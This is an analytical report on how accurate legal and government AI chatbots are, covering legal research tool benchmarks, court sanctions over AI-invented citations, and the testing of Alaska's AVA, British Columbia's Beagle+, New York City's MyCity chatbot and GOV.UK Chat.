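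The specialist products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for their sources. Participants scored 14 points lower on average on questions involving more than one jurisdiction. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks partly because they wrote shorter answers that left out some of the required points. The lawyers also received fewer zeros than the AI products, which matters if one completely wrong answer does more harm than several incomplete ones.

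The Vals AI test does not provide a new hallucination rate, because its scores don't separate invented cases from weak but genuine sources. It also leaves out the market leaders. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. If vendors tend to withdraw after poor results, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

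A more recent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), measures unsupported claims, but in systems the researchers built themselves. They combined two search methods with four language models and asked 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The best combination, which used GPT-5, had rates of 8% on the civil code and 20% on data protection law.

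The civil code figures need some caution. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. By their definitions, the stricter rate cannot exceed the broader one, but for the best system on the civil code, the stricter rate is 16.6% and the broader rate is 8.3%.

The data protection results show why longer answers are more likely to contain an error. Only 1.5% of the best system's claims were unsupported, but its answers averaged about 18 claims each. If errors occurred at random, about 24% of such answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.985¹⁸), close to the 20% that the researchers found. Magesh and colleagues suggested that length might also explain Westlaw's high error rate, since its answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI averaged 219. A vendor could therefore lower its error rate by shortening its answers, which would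 also leave lawyers with less to check.

Independent evidence on the leading products is still scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, lists only one study of errors in commercial research tools, apparently the Stanford one. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the large law firm Paul Weiss tested a product for nearly a year and a half without developing "hard metrics", because checking the answers took so much work that any efficiency gain was difficult to measure.

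The Vals AI test also does not show what happens when a lawyer uses one of these tools, because it scored the software and the lawyers separately. A lawyer might correct most of the tool's errors when checking carefully but file them when in a hurry. Court decisions provide some evidence about lawyers in a hurry.

### What courts have found

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Such incidents were an anomaly then but have become a recurring problem, according to Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue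 Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed the US entries up to October 2025 and found 160 cases involving people who represented themselves and 114 involving lawyers. Of the 129 firms and offices behind the lawyers' filings, half were solo practices and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. Small and solo practices dominate the US profession and may file a similar share of all court papers, so these figures do not prove that small firms are more careless.

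Pfefferkorn's list also includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, which each have more than 1,000 lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes hallucinations in filings by prominent firms as recently as April 2026.

Only 34 of the 114 cases involving lawyers named the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in at least six and LexisNexis's in three. These numbers partly reflect how many lawyers use each product, so they don't show which product is safest. But paying for a specialist tool does not remove the risk of errors. In one week of April 2026, Charlotin's database recorded a $2,500 sanction for three invented cases in a filing linked to Protégé and a $1,001 fine for an invented case linked to CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters advertises CoCounsel Legal to small firms as a way to "cite with confidence". Courts often depend on the lawyer's own account of which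 tool produced an error, and a lawyer may have used several.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) has a more detailed record. A court-appointed lawyer in a criminal appeal had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. The lawyer then spent six hours adding to the draft. The cited cases were real, but three quotations did not appear in any of the cited sources, and the brief said the court had reversed a longer sentence in one case when it had upheld it. The judges' first clue was the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed the lawyer from the case, refused payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. The client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

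Judges have also put invented cases into their own decisions. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State*. Charlotin's database lists two invented cases and two misrepresented ones in that matter, and attributes the errors to both a prosecutor and a judge. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. India's Supreme Court is examining a claim that a Mumbai tribunal cited invented judgments, though the court has not confirmed that AI was involved.

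An error in a judge's order is worse than one in a lawyer's brief because the order takes effect unless somebody appeals. Such an error also weakens the assumption that the court will catch what the lawyers miss. In another case, a judge removed lawyers on both sides over their use of AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). If both sides rely on AI without checking it, neither is likely to expose the other's errors.

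### Why the count is not an error rate

Researchers can't calculate an error rate from the database, because it gives neither the total number of faulty filings nor the number of filings prepared with AI. It omits invented cases that nobody noticed and those that judges handled without a written decision. It probably misses a larger share of misdescribed cases, because someone has to read the cited decision to find them. The *Farris* brief might have escaped suspicion if the lawyer had renamed the file.

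The number of filings prepared with AI is also unknown, but it may be very large. Stanford HAI noted in November 2026 that research by Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford study, had found signs of AI use in more than a third of certain civil lawsuits filed this year in two California counties. The figure excludes debt collection cases, and AI-detection software can be wrong. But if use is anywhere near that common, even a few thousand known failures could be a small fraction of the filings prepared with AI.

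The trend is just as hard to interpret. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts US decisions involving a lawyer in the same database and finds 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October, a pace of about 465 for the full year and more than double the 2025 total. But the tools may well have improved while the count rose. If ten times as many lawyers used AI and each made half as many errors, cases would still rise fivefold. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented citations, and orders often appear months after the filing.

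A court could estimate the share of briefs that cite invented cases by checking every citation in a random sample. If it checked 300 briefs and found no invented cases, the rule of three would put that share below about 1%. Software could do much of this work, and Charlotin has built a reference checker that detects hallucinations. Checking whether real cases support the points they are cited for would take longer, because a lawyer would have to read the cases.

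### What courts and firms require

The Sixth Circuit held in *Farris* that lawyers must verify both the citations and the legal statements they submit, whatever tool they use. The duty comes from existing rules on competence and honesty towards the court. The judges cited the Stanford study and said the duty applies even when a trusted legal technology company supplies the tool. They also faulted the lawyer for leaving staff to supervise the AI-generated work.

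The R Street Institute counts 38 states where courts or bar associations have issued rules or guidance on AI. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a statement on the first page of any filing prepared with AI, while New York's state courts discourage disclosure requirements. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Read narrowly, that wording would allow a correctly cited case that a later court had overturned, though the general duty of competence would still prohibit citing it.

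Disclosure helps the judge know which filings to check but does not make them more accurate. A certificate of verification may prompt a lawyer to look up the cited cases, or signing it may become a formality, as acknowledging red alerts did at Penda.

There is little evidence that any of these rules work. By May 2024 more than 25 federal judges had issued orders on AI, and in July the American Bar Association published a formal opinion on it. Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of cases followed that opinion. These cases do not prove that the guidance failed, because AI use was growing and there might have been even more cases without the guidance. A fairer test would compare random samples of filings from similar courts with and without verification requirements.

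Fines have grown as well. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* reports that a federal court in Oregon fined one lawyer more than $100,000 in early 2026. Fines that large should deter lawyers who know the risk, but Pfefferkorn found many cases in which the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could produce false results.

Training should help, but it does not guarantee that lawyers read the cases they cite. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a law firm that had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 of its staff. One of its lawyers, who led the firm's subcommittee on AI, was responsible for a court filing that contained nonexistent quotations. After learning of the error, the lawyer sent the court a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but still described the cases inaccurately. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 and did not sanction the firm.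 This one case cannot show how many errors the training prevented.

Lawyers' professional training and discipline do not cover people who represent themselves, who may also be more likely to get a wrong answer from a language model. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that they often describe their problem in everyday words or start from a common misconception about the law, which the model may then build on. They also usually have less practice than a lawyer in judging whether a case supports the answer.

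## Legal self-help chatbots in Alaska and British Columbia

Some courts and non-profits have built chatbots for people without a lawyer. The Alaska Court System's Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's estate. People's Law School, a non-profit that publishes free legal information, runs Beagle+, which covers everyday legal problems in British Columbia. Both chatbots must give safe guidance to users who may not recognise a wrong answer, and each organisation had only a few people to check that the guidance was safe.

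### Information without advice

In the United States, people who are not lawyers may give legal information but not legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tests chatbots against that rule with 65 conversations based on court cases about people who had practised law without being lawyers. AVA must observe the same distinction. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, AVA can describe procedures and identify forms, but cannot tell users what to do in their case or predict what will happen.

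Users do not phrase their questions to fit that rule. One of the court's test questions is "My mom died and I don't know what to do." A good reply has to be specific enough to help this person find the right form without making the decision for them.

Both chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a summary of a webinar by the two teams, describes how Alaska's staff rewrote the court's material as question-and-answer pairs and vetted them. British Columbia's Beagle+ searches existing web pages, which a program checks every night for changes. Alaska's approach gives staff more control over the text the model is given, but they have to maintain the pairs by hand.

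### Fifteen months instead of three

AVA began as a three-month project. By January 2026 it had taken well over a year and three months, according to Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, which provided the first grant. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) quotes Souza and several court officials on the reasons. In February 2025, *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) had already described AVA as in its final testing phase.

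Stacey Marz, the court's administrative director, wanted AVA to match the staff of Alaska's family law helpline, who listen to a caller's situation and explain what the court can offer. Marz was content to release an imperfect first version of other software and improve it later, but AVA needed to be "100% accurate" because someone who acted on a wrong answer could harm themselves, their family or the estate.

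In testing, AVA went outside the documents it was supposed to use. When the team asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, but Alaska has no law school. The team had compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Souza said they had trouble with hallucinations whichever model they used. Tom Martin, a lawyer whose company LawDroid built AVA, then worked extensively to restrict it to the relevant probate documents.

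Early versions also offered condolences. People who tried them said they were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss, so the team removed most of the sympathetic language. A lawyer checking the replies for legal accuracy would have had no reason to flag the condolences.

Marz eventually gave up trying to match the helpline's staff because AVA's answers were sometimes inaccurate or incomplete. Incomplete answers are a particular problem in probate, where the right procedure can depend on facts the user has not mentioned. AVA asks follow-up questions, such as how much the estate is worth, but Marz was still not confident that it could do the staff's job.

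### From 91 test questions to 16

The team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, they asked AVA each one, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then made corrections. The long version of the list in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) is numbered only to 89 and repeats some questions, such as whether an estate can lease out a fishing permit.

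Jeannie Sato, who directs the court's access to justice services, told NBC News that the full test took too long to run and evaluate because people had to review the answers. Martin said that under one set-up 20 queries cost only about 11 cents. At that rate, all 91 would cost about 50 cents. If a lawyer needed ten minutes to check each answer against the court's pages, a full run would take about 15 hours, and the team would have to repeat it after every significant change to the instructions, the documents or the model.

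Sato's team had few people to do this. In a later article in the same series, Runyon reports that Alaska started with the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys, and that such a project often takes about 30% of each person's time. For an attorney on a 40-hour week, that is 12 hours. At ten minutes per answer, one full run of the test would take longer than that, while sixteen answers would take under three hours.

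The team chose some of the 16 questions because AVA had previously answered them incorrectly, some because they were complicated, and some because they were basic and likely to be asked often. This is a sensible selection for checking whether an update has broken something, but a poor basis for estimating how often AVA is wrong.

If AVA answered all 16 questions correctly, it could still be wrong about one time in six. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at 3/16, or 19%, but that approximation is rough for so few cases, and the exact formula gives 17% (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). With 91 correct answers out of 91, the limit would be about 3%. Neither result would establish the 100% accuracy that Marz wanted.

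Even the 17% is not strictly valid, because the calculation assumes a random sample of users' questions. LawDroid had already corrected AVA's answers to the questions it used to get wrong, so right answers to those show that the corrections still work but little about errors nobody has found. Including them makes AVA look more accurate than it is. The complicated questions probably make it look less accurate, since AVA probably does worse on them than on ordinary ones. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without testing AVA on real questions. The 16 questions are also not independent. One is about which bills to pay first and the next is about which creditors to pay first, so AVA is likely to get both right or both wrong.

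The short version in the Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) also omits questions like "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me," which are in the long version. AVA cannot represent anyone or handle a case of domestic violence, but it needs to say so clearly and direct the user to help. The short version also has no question about where to get legal help, the question that produced the imaginary law school. If a new model made that mistake again, AVA could still pass all 16 questions.

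Adding three or four such questions would take a lawyer less than an hour per run. The court could also add a few randomly chosen questions from the long list each time, so that staff would test most of the list over several updates.

### Beagle+'s 42 questions

People's Law School used questions from real people, who had put them to an earlier version of the chatbot or asked them through its other services. People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes the resulting set of 42, which it published together with the chatbot's answers and the reviewers' ratings. It deliberately chose difficult questions, because models nearly always answered easy ones well. They fell into five groups:

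- eight subtle, high-risk questions that its websites answer very well
- eight subtle questions that its websites do not answer at all
- nine subtle questions that its websites do not answer, though they cover the topic
- five questions that require up-to-date knowledge of the law
- 12 questions from recent conversations, to make the mix of topics more like real use.

The second and third groups test what the chatbot does when its documents do not contain the answer. A model may then answer from its training data instead, as AVA may have done with the law school. Seventeen of the 42 questions are of this kind, so testers have many chances to catch a chatbot that invents answers.

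For each question, staff wrote an ideal answer and listed the points it should include. Three lawyers then reviewed the chatbot's answers for safety and for value. A safe answer was legally accurate on anything that affected the user's rights or the steps they might take. An answer could still be safe if it got a minor detail slightly wrong, such as the name of an agency. Value covered tone, helpfulness and whether the language helped the user take a next step.

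The separate ratings matter because a chatbot can be safe without being useful. A chatbot that answered every question with "see a lawyer" would probably get the highest rating for safety, but it would not help the many users who came to it because they could not afford a lawyer.

### What raised the number of safe answers

Between September and November 2023, People's Law School tested seven combinations of model, instructions and search settings. Each one answered all 42 questions.

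| Configuration | Safe | Unsafe | Very unsafe | Very valuable | Not valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first instructions | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-4, first instructions | 37 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, second instructions | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The same with less random variation | 39 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-4, third instructions | 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
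| GPT-4 Turbo, third instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 3 |

The third and fourth rows give the clearest comparison, because only the model changed. GPT-3.5 gave 35 safe answers and GPT-4 gave 41. If GPT-4's one failure was on a question that GPT-3.5 also failed, GPT-4 did better on six questions and worse on none. If the models were equally good, that result would be as likely as six coin tosses all landing heads, which is one in 64. If GPT-4 failed on a different question, it did better on seven and worse on one, and the probability of a result at least that good for GPT-4 by chance is about one in 28. The improvement was therefore probably real.

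The model alone did not produce the improvement, since GPT-4 had given only 37 safe answers with the first instructions. The second instructions added "Think step-by-step", but the team also changed the search to supply five passages of about 200 words instead of three whole web pages, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. GPT-3.5 stayed at 35 with the same new instruction, which slightly suggests that the shorter passages helped, though a stronger model may also make better use of the instruction.

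The later changes mostly made the answers more useful. The third set of instructions required the model to link to its sources and write at a level suited to 13- or 14-year-olds, and the number of very valuable answers rose from one to ten. Switching to GPT-4 Turbo raised it to 25. A safety score alone would not have shown this improvement, because two of the configurations each gave 41 safe answers.

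People's Law School concludes that answers became more consistently safe as testing progressed. The total number of safe answers did rise, but the first and final configurations each gave one very unsafe answer. The final configuration gave 41 safe answers. The one just before it gave 40, with two unsafe answers and no very unsafe ones. If a very unsafe answer does more than twice as much harm as an unsafe one, the earlier of these two configurations was safer.

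Forty-two answers are too few to settle that choice. One very unsafe answer in 42 is a rate of 2.4%, but by the standard calculation the true rate on questions of this difficulty could be as high as about 11%. Another run of the same configuration might also have produced two such answers or none. Asking the riskiest questions several times would have given a better estimate, but there would have been more answers to read. The seven configurations had already produced 294, which would take one lawyer 49 hours to review at ten minutes each.

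Other organisations can now reuse the questions, answers and ratings without starting from nothing, though newer models may have seen them in training.

### The 99% figure

Runyon reports that Beagle+ reached "a 99% accuracy rate in legal conversations" after repeated testing and refinement. The Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that accuracy was 70% with GPT-3.5, rose to 90% with GPT-4, and reached 99% after the team improved the search, filtered responses and added legal oversight. Neither Runyon nor the Laboratory explains what counted as accurate, who judged it or how many conversations were assessed.

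The figure cannot be a score on the 42 published questions, because one failure would give 97.6% and none would give 100%. The earlier figures do not match the published safety ratings either, since GPT-3.5 gave 35 safe answers out of 42, or 83%.

The 99% may instead come from real conversations. According to Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of a second webinar, in February 2025, legal experts had reviewed more than 5,300 interactions with the chatbot. An accuracy rate of 99% is plausible there, because ordinary questions are easier than the test questions. But an answer with the wrong agency name counted as safe in the test, and it might count as accurate here. The reviewers may also have judged their own organisation's product leniently. Without a definition of accuracy, nobody can compare the 99% with a figure for AVA or any other chatbot.

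### Reading every conversation

People's Law School reports in *Beagle+ is generating attention* (2025) that its lawyers had reviewed every conversation so far for accuracy and helpfulness. This avoids unrepresentative test questions, because the lawyers read what people really ask.

Conflicting user numbers make it harder to judge how much work the review took. The Cyberjustice Laboratory gives more than 6,000 users in its summary of the January 2025 webinar and more than 65,500 in its summary of the one three weeks later. The second number probably has a digit too many, because if it were right, the 5,300 reviewed interactions would be far from every conversation. At 5,300 interactions in the first year, the lawyers would have had about 100 a week to read, or eight or nine hours' work at five minutes each.

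A small team can manage that, but it probably costs much more than the software, which runs for less than $200 a month. Ten times as many users would require more than two full-time lawyers.

Users' ratings are cheaper to collect but cannot replace this review. The Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that 79% of respondents found Beagle+ helpful, but also that the chatbot originally reinforced the mistaken belief that private car sales are always final. A buyer who already believed this would have had no reason to complain about the answer and might have given up a valid claim against the seller.

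By August 2025, People's Law School was using software called Langfuse to test a model grader alongside its lawyers' reviews, aiming to rely less on manual review over time. The conversations the lawyers have already judged are ideal for testing the grader, but overall agreement would be a misleading measure. If 99% of conversations are accurate, a grader that approves everything will agree with the lawyers 99% of the time and catch no errors. The share of faulty conversations that the grader flags would be a more useful measure. With only about 50 faulty conversations, that share would be a rough estimate, and it would be rougher for the very unsafe errors, which matter most but would be fewer.

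### AVA since its release

AVA became available to the public in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage, whose February episode featured Sato, Martin and Souza. An unsigned article, Techdatorom's *Alaska court AI chatbot paused after accuracy and privacy issues* (2026), gives a different account that is almost certainly wrong. It claims that the court launched its chatbot in November 2025 and had disabled it by 3 January after complaints, but NBC News reported on 3 January that the launch was still planned for late January. The article also claims that the court did not store conversations, whereas the court's FAQ says that it keeps transcripts.

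The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page offers the chatbot to anyone, but neither that page nor the FAQ says how many people have used it or how often it was wrong. AVA's first months in use therefore provide no public evidence of whether it is safe. The FAQ says only that the court may review transcripts to improve AVA, and that it may have outside organisations audit the answers and publish a report. Before the launch, Martin expected the team to check AVA regularly and update its instructions or models as suppliers retired old models.

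For now, users do much of the checking. Each answer links to the court pages it relies on, and the FAQ tells users to read them. The links make an invented rule easier to spot, but someone new to probate may not notice that a real rule does not apply to their case, or that AVA has left out a step. Clinicians and lawyers often miss errors in their own fields, and AVA's users have less training and may be grieving.

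The court could use the transcripts to estimate AVA's error rate on real questions, which it cannot do with its 16 test questions. If attorneys read 20 randomly chosen conversations a week, they would have read about 1,000 after a year. At five minutes each, this would take under two hours a week. The court could also add the questions AVA got wrong to its test list. This would mainly help later users, because AVA tells people not to enter their names or addresses, so the court usually couldn't contact someone who had received a wrong answer.

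## New York City's business chatbot: public testing by journalists

Alaska's court staff tested AVA for more than a year before the public could use it, but New York City opened its chatbot for business owners to everyone when it announced the tool on 16 October 2023. The best-known test of the chatbot's accuracy came from journalists five months later.

The chatbot was part of MyCity, a portal meant to bring the city's services together. In its press release *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on avoiding violations and fines. The software passed material from those pages to a model supplied through Microsoft, at first OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At the launch event (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023), Mayor Eric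 Adams argued that people would get the right answers because the chatbot was limited to information the city knew was accurate.

Reporters from The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, asked the chatbot questions that a business owner or landlord might ask. Their article, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, published on 29 March 2024, reports that the answers were often incomplete and that some would have led owners to break the law.

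### Three wrong answers

When a reporter asked whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, the chatbot answered yes. Quartz pointed out that New York's Department of Labor prohibits this. Wilkins quotes more of the answer in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*. The chatbot correctly reported, from the city's page on payroll and tips, that employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer. It then continued, "therefore, as an employer, you are allowed to take a portion". The duty to report tips does not determine who keeps them, so the chatbot reasoned incorrectly from a correct source. The search apparently also failed to supply the prohibition, though the 2,000 pages may not have contained it, since it is a state rule. With only the reporting page, the model should have replied that it could not answer.

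In The Markup's tests, the chatbot also answered that a restaurant could refuse cash because no city regulations required businesses to accept it. The city council had passed a law requiring this in 2020. The city's own consumer protection policies, quoted by Entrepreneur, state that from 19 November 2020 "stores must accept cash". The fault was probably in retrieval, because a model that had received that sentence would have had to contradict it to give this answer. Either the search missed the page or the page was not in the collection. The model then added a second error by treating the absence of a rule in its passages as proof that no rule existed.

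The third question was whether landlords must accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers. They must, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot gave one Markup reporter the answer yes, then answered no to ten other staff members. According to Quartz, the city's website stated that discrimination by lawful source of income had been illegal since 2008. But the chatbot drew on pages from the Department of Small Business Services, and those pages may well not have covered housing. If so, no search of them could have found the rule, and the chatbot should have declined to answer.

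The last two diagnoses are inferences, because outsiders can't see which passages the model received. The city's staff could have checked them if their logs recorded those passages. The three answers still show why Adams's argument was too optimistic. A model can draw a false conclusion from accurate pages or answer a question the pages don't cover.

### A short list of questions

Ordinary questions were enough to produce all of these errors. The city had promised to help owners avoid fines, so its staff could have tested the chatbot by rewriting common violations as questions from an owner hoping for a convenient answer. The errors reported by The Markup, Entrepreneur and Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, are enough to write eight such questions.

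| Question | Correct answer | Chatbot's answer, spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take a share of my workers' tips? | No | Yes |
| Can my shop refuse cash? | No | Yes |
| Must I accept tenants with housing vouchers? | Yes, with few exceptions | No |
| What is the minimum wage? | $16 an hour | $15 an hour |
| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | Yes | No |
| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | No | Yes |
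| Can I fire someone for complaining of sexual harassment? | No | Yes |
| Must my business compost? | Yes | No |

At ten minutes per answer, a lawyer would need 80 minutes to check all eight. Every error in the table understated what the law required of the owner. Understating the law is more harmful than overstating it, both for an employer who wants to avoid a fine and for the employee.

The table lists only published failures, so it cannot be used to estimate an error rate. But the voucher error was easy to find, since all ten Markup staff members who asked about vouchers got a wrong answer. If the chatbot had been wrong about vouchers less than 74% of the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been less than 5% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A tester who asked that question once would therefore probably have seen the mistake. The version released at launch was probably similar, since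 the chatbot used GPT-3.5 until the summer of 2024.

### The city's defence

Adams acknowledged that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. He said technology had to go into a "real environment to iron out the kinks". A city spokesperson said the pilot had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers.

This defence is partly right, because real users ask things that no tester thinks of, as Stanford found when it sorted ChatEHR's queries. But the city's rules on cash and tips were known before launch, and testers could have foreseen that owners might ask about them. Real use also exposes an error only if somebody recognises it. Andrew Rigie, who leads an association of restaurants and bars, told The Markup that one business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless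 and irresponsible".

The city moved the chatbot from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and added controls on questions outside its scope, according to the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, in a council hearing recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). Fraser also said that staff had searched for every time anyone had asked one of the questions in the news reports, and had found few problems beyond the reported cases. Such a search is a good use of logs because it can show how many people received a known wrong answer. However, Fraser gave no count, and finding few errors on those questions would be little evidence of how the chatbot answered questions that journalists had not tried.

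### What the city tested before launch

In citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024), Fraser described "a substantial amount of in house testing", along with "sentiment testing", in which members of the public tried the chatbot and gave their impressions of its look and feel. People trying a chatbot can't judge whether its account of the law is right unless they already know the law.

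It is much less clear what the in-house tests covered. When a council member asked about accuracy testing before launch, another official from Fraser's office could not answer, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). The city's auditors later asked too, and received a one-page summary of a 2023 test, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), which examines the whole MyCity portal. The summary was not detailed enough for them to tell whether the office had tested for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. The office insisted that it did red-team the chatbot. The public record does not show whether it never asked the obvious legal questions, asked them and launched despite wrong answers, or happened to get correct answers.

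### What the city measured afterwards

By 2025 the office produced weekly reports on the chatbot. It claimed in its reply to the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, produced almost no hallucinations, and received negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses (New York City Comptroller, 2025). The auditors reported that 71% of feedback was negative.

Both feedback figures appear to come from the same 50 negative ratings. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Fifty were negative, which is 71% of the ratings and about 2.3% of the questions. Neither percentage measures how often the chatbot was wrong. The office's percentage treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied, while the auditors' covers only the roughly 3% who left one.

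The accuracy figure also depended on the denominator. The office divided by the number of prompts it had "recorded", which was smaller than the number of questions asked, and left out responses it had marked as having "room for improvement". When the auditors divided by all questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Their method may be too harsh, since it counts every unrecorded question as a failure. At about 1,100 questions a month, between 80 and 170 would have had no accurate answer on record.

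The auditors also ran their own tests. When they asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but when they asked again it gave a detailed answer. It answered a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", which suggests that people with limited English would get less from it. The office's August report recorded no inconsistent answers. A reviewer who reads logged conversations one at a time will rarely notice inconsistency, because few users ask the same thing twice. Testers have to repeat questions on purpose to find it, and the auditors needed only a handful of attempts.

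### Cost and removal

The chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The $100 million in the audit covers all of MyCity. If traffic had always matched that of July and August 2025, the chatbot would have received about 31,000 questions in its 28 months, and building it would have cost roughly $20 per question. Traffic in other months may have been quite different.

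Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and named it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had read the press reports and suggested cutting it. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down, more because of the journalists' work and the budget gap than because of anything in the weekly reports. A notice said that its "beta test has ended". The chatbot had never left beta, and the office had told the auditors it had no plans to move it out.

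### GOV.UK Chat

When New York launched its chatbot, Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) was testing much the same technology. Its GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the guidance on the government's website, and the 2023 version also used a GPT-3.5 model. GDS chose a staged release, in which a product goes to a small group first and to larger groups as the results improve. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) describes three internal phases, including red-teaming, then a trial with a dozen users and a pilot to which GDS invited 1,000 people.

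In a survey of 157 users, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts checked a sample of answers and found they were not accurate enough for the site, and GDS did not open the tool to the public. Some queries had failed because the relevant page was too long for the model, so GDS began working on better ways to divide pages. It also planned to improve the search and help users ask clearer questions.

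The next stage was for people running businesses, the same audience New York's chatbot had. The press release *Government's experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses* announced a trial with up to 15,000 of them in November 2024. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports results from a web pilot, apparently the same trial, in which 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. They noticed that the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because of how a question was phrased, so they had it ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous.

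In a second pilot, 641 people had access to a version of the chatbot inside the GOV.UK phone app for four weeks. This version answered 88% of questions within its scope, and GDS put its accuracy at 90%, up from 76% at the chatbot's earliest benchmark. Usefulness was 73% and satisfaction was 64%.

Satisfaction hardly changed between the first pilot and the last, while accuracy rose by 14 points. The surveys were too small to detect a modest change. The app survey had only 45 responses, so its margin of error was about 14 points either way. Users also reacted to things other than accuracy, such as speed. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster replies. If GDS had relied on satisfaction alone, it would have had little reason to prefer the later version to the one it held back.

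The accuracy figures of 95% for New York's chatbot and 90% for Britain's do not show which was more accurate, because the two organisations graded different questions and calculated accuracy differently. GDS counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published content, and many of its failures were answers that covered only part of the question. New York left doubtful responses out of its calculation. GDS's figure also does not separate harmless omissions from errors that could lead to a fine or the loss of a benefit, whereas People's Law School rated safety separately.

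Government Digital Service (2026) announced the chatbot's release in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the app had 563,000 registered users, who must opt in to use the chatbot, and that the chatbot now runs on Anthropic's Claude. GDS planned to begin testing ways to offer the chatbot across the website later in 2026.

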